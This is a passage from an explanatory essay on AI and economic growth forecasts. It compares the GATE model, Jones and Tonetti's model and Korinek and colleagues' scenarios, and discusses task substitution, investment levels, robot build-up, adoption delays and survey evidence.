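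Bayesian Investor attributes the slow growth in these simulations almost entirely to σ, but in the table the pace of automation matters at least as much. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases Φ by a third, while moving from the past pace of automation to the computer industry's pace doubles it. Unfortunately, the figure for the pace came from asking ChatGPT.

### Why growth takes off sooner in GATE

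GATE combines a standard growth model with estimates of how computing power and better algorithms expand what AI can do. According to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of the tasks people do. Growth above 30% a year requires automating roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. In GATE, a task counts as automated once AI is able to do it, whether or not anyone uses AI for it.

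These figures surprised Potlogea and Ho, who had expected the Baumol constraint to be stronger. They don't believe all of the figures. With default settings, the model projects that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely.

A rough calculation shows where the speed comes from. Suppose AI supplies 30% of human tasks in unlimited amounts and the displaced workers move to the other 70%. GATE's setting for substitution between tasks corresponds to a σ of about 0.6. Treating human tasks as the whole economy, output then rises about 2.5-fold. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, it rises about 1.7-fold. The effect on growth depends on how long the change takes:

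| Time taken to automate 30% of human tasks | Average growth from this alone (σ = 0.6) | Average growth from this alone (σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 35% a year | 19% a year |
| 5 years | 20% | 11% |
| 9 years (computer industry's pace) | 11% | 6% |
| 21 years (past average pace) | 4% | 2% |

Automating 30% of tasks is therefore compatible with both forecasts. Growth would be close to explosive if this took three years, but might not visibly change if it took 21, because ordinary growth of 2% already includes the effects of past automation. A higher σ roughly doubles the growth rate in each row, but the speed of automation matters more.

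GATE gets there quickly largely because its level of investment is so high. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of its output in capital of every kind. GATE instead calculates the investment that would be best for consumers over time, which starts at 24% of world output for AI alone. For 2025 that came to $25 trillion, or 50 times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The reasoning is that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so enormous spending on a technology that could do all their work would be justified even if the spending brought full automation forward by only a few years.

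Actual investment was far below $25 trillion. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, though they admit they can't fully explain it. The gap is at least as good a reason to distrust GATE's dates, which depend on investment that didn't happen. It casts less doubt on the model's estimates of growth at a given level of automation, although the speed of investment affects those too.

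Potlogea and Ho also tested three changes meant to slow growth in their model. In the first, AI developers capture only part of the value they create, so they invest less. In the second, investors see a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks. In the third, displaced workers can't move to other tasks at all, which makes the remaining tasks scarcer. With all three changes, the model's economy still grows 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and growth becomes explosive at around full automation. East Asian economies grew at about 12% a year at their fastest in the twentieth century.

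Another objection is that GATE has only one consumption good. Slow tasks can hold back production in the model, but households can't spend a growing share of their budgets on slow-growing services, such as nursing or concerts, because these aren't separate goods. If half of all spending went to services whose output grew 1% a year, and the other half to goods whose output grew 20%, measured growth would be 10.5%. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why growth is faster in GATE than in Jones and Tonetti's model, which also has a single final good. If it is right, both models overstate how fast GDP would grow.

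GATE also leaves out robots and the time companies take to adopt a new technology. The lack of robots matters more at higher thresholds. Korinek and colleagues put 62% of American workers in cognitive occupations, so AI could reach 30% of tasks entirely through work on computers, but it could hardly reach 70% without machines that do physical work. GATE also has no general productivity growth and can't represent AI systems that rapidly improve their own software. These omissions push in the opposite direction from the first two, and there is no obvious way to tell which have the larger effect.

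### What a calibration to the past may miss

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* responds to the January draft, but most of its criticisms also apply to the later versions. One is that AI may change numbers that Jones and Tonetti take from past data, such as how much harder new ideas become to find. The essay argues that existing ideas could become more useful for finding new ones if AI helps scientists search and combine earlier work. The forecast is very sensitive to such changes. If 1% more research eventually increased the stock of ideas by half a per cent, instead of a third of a per cent, Φ in the slower scenario would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4.

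AI may also make people better at the tasks they keep. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a worker or a machine does each task, so an electrician with an AI assistant is no better at wiring than one without. People in the model improve at their tasks by 0.5% a year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection. Doubling it to 1% would raise Φ above 1.

A more fundamental criticism is that the model has only one stock of ideas. Better AI training methods and better cement recipes both add to this stock, which grows about 1% a year, so the loop takes decades. AI research could have a much faster loop of its own. If a separate stock of AI ideas grew 50% a year and had the same diminishing returns, half the effect of extra research would arrive in under six months instead of 23 years.

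Davidson, Halperin and colleagues modelled loops of this kind to reach their estimate, described earlier, of a singularity within six years. That is closer to the 40 years in Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario than it sounds, because the six years begin only once AI has taken over software research, while the 40 years include the time machines take to become that capable.

Korinek and colleagues reach a very different result for research, although Korinek also co-authored the six-year estimate. In their most extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, yet the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. Research in this model still needs physical work, such as running experiments, and the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. They say the result is probably a lower bound. Much of the disagreement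 is about whether AI can improve AI quickly without waiting for laboratories, factories or chips.

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. He attributes nearly all of the difference to when robots can do general work as well as a typical person, which he expects by about 2030, while Jones's scenario implies the 2040s or later. His main evidence is that the length of the tasks AI can complete has been growing rapidly.

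Agreeing on that date might not bring forecasts much closer together, however. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mostly because experts disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will exist. Two economists could both expect capable robots in 2030 and still give very different forecasts for 2040.

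The historical record supports the sceptics. American income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electric light, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet arrived. Several of these inventions also automated parts of research by giving scientists better instruments. Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the latest one needed to maintain 2%. He calls this view pessimistic but possible. Conversable Economist finds it persuasive enough to expect only modest effects on growth for a decade or two.

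The historical record is good evidence that one very useful technology doesn't have to raise the growth rate. It is weaker evidence about a technology that could eventually do all work, because no earlier technology could. Jones expects AI's effects to arrive slowly, but still to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### From a capable machine to a working one

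Even a robot that can do a job doesn't raise output until somebody has built it, installed it and changed the business around it. In an economy where machines build machines, construction time lowers the growth rate, because each generation of machines can't be built until the one before is running. Take the fully automated economy from earlier that invests a fifth of its output and grows 30% a year. If new machines take a year to start producing after someone pays for them, it grows 23% a year instead. A two-year delay reduces growth to 19%, and a five-year delay to 13%.

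The delay therefore lowers the growth rate for as long as it lasts, rather than just postponing the same growth. Electricity could easily cause such a delay, because a robot factory that takes six months to build is of little use if the power station and grid connection take five years.

There would also be few robots at first. Binder estimated that a fully automated economy with realistic saving could double its factories in one to two years. Suppose there are 100,000 general-purpose robots in 2030 and their number doubles at that rate. They would match the American workforce of 165 million after nearly 11 doublings, between 2041 and 2051. Robots that work day and night could each cover about four people's hours, which would bring this forward by two to four years. Companies could save more time by converting existing car factories, and growth would pick up well before robots were as numerous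 as workers. Still, 30% growth by 2040 would require a very fast build-up even if Bayesian Investor is right about 2030.

Companies then have to reorganise. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s, but American factories didn't finish converting to electric power until the 1940s, Rinehart (2026) noted in written testimony to the US Senate's banking committee. Rinehart drew on the economic historian Paul David, who called the change "long-delayed and far from automatic".

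AI may spread faster than electricity did, because a company can start using it without replacing machinery. But the company still has to decide who checks the AI's work and who is responsible for mistakes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* criticizes recent growth models for leaving out this stage and assuming that AI's work is immediately worth as much as work a person has checked.

AI that can do a task may still be far from replacing the job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more. Jones says this is because they do much more than read scans. Similarly, people still drive most cars more than 20 years after the Pentagon's research agency held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

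Licensing and laws that require a human can extend the delay, but their effect depends on how much work they cover. Suppose the law reserves a tenth of all tasks for people, and machines do the rest in unlimited amounts. With a σ of 0.3, output can still rise 2.7-fold if displaced workers stay idle, or 27-fold if they all move into the protected tasks. That allows 4 to 13 years of 30% growth before the protected work becomes the limit.

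Few legislators would consider growth limits when writing such a law, and the lost growth would be easy to miss at first. It would become obvious once protected services took up most of people's spending. Pressure to change the law would then grow, so legal delays seem more likely to last years or decades than forever. However, a law that protects many voters' incomes could survive a long time.

Jones adds that harm from AI may not be delayed in the same way. Nearly all of an economy's links must become stronger before growth takes off, but damage to a single link can do great harm. An AI that is excellent only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before it had any effect on GDP.

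### What the current evidence can tell us

AI hasn't yet had a clear effect on the economy as a whole, partly because people use it for so little of their work. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026, AI had reached about 14% of the tasks in the American economy, but people used it for only about a tenth of the work in those tasks, or roughly 1.4% of all work.

The paper assumes that AI raises productivity by 35% to 57% where people use it. By its arithmetic, that would have raised total factor productivity by 0.25% to 0.4%, which would be very hard to detect in national statistics. The lack of a visible boost is therefore weak evidence against fast growth later, though it doesn't support a forecast of fast growth either.

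Their three scenarios begin from the same figures for 2026 and differ in what happens next:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work involving AI in 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | About 120% |
| Part of AI use that replaces people | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

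These models give similar results once they share a pace of automation. In the extreme scenario, which comes from a model whose authors include Jones, AI takes part in 30% of work by 2030, and the economy grows 15.4% a year with a σ of 0.5. That is comparable to GATE's 20%. At the past pace of 1.7% a year, machines would take over only about 6% of human tasks in the same three and a half years.

Korinek and colleagues don't say how likely each scenario is. They compare the modest scenario to work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. The substantial scenario is similar to forecasts that banks and consultants published in 2023, and it also matches what the public expects. The researchers surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much time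 it will save. Putting each person's answers into the model gives a median growth rate of 5.3% in 2030, with the middle half of results between 3% and 10%. Respondents disagree just as much about the technology itself, and about 30% expect AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

Few people have put probabilities on explosive growth. Trammell, who expects full automation, gives about even odds that growth never rises more than tenfold. Potlogea and Ho think only that anyone who puts the chance of explosive growth this century below 1% or above 99% is probably overconfident.

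The next few years should narrow this uncertainty. Nearly all of the difference between Korinek and colleagues' scenarios appears after 2027, and it depends heavily on AI's share of work. To get from 1.4% in mid-2026 to the 2030 figures, that share has to grow by about a third each year in the modest scenario, about 85% in the substantial one, and about 140% in the extreme one. Surveys of how people and companies use AI could detect differences that large well before they showed up in GDP.
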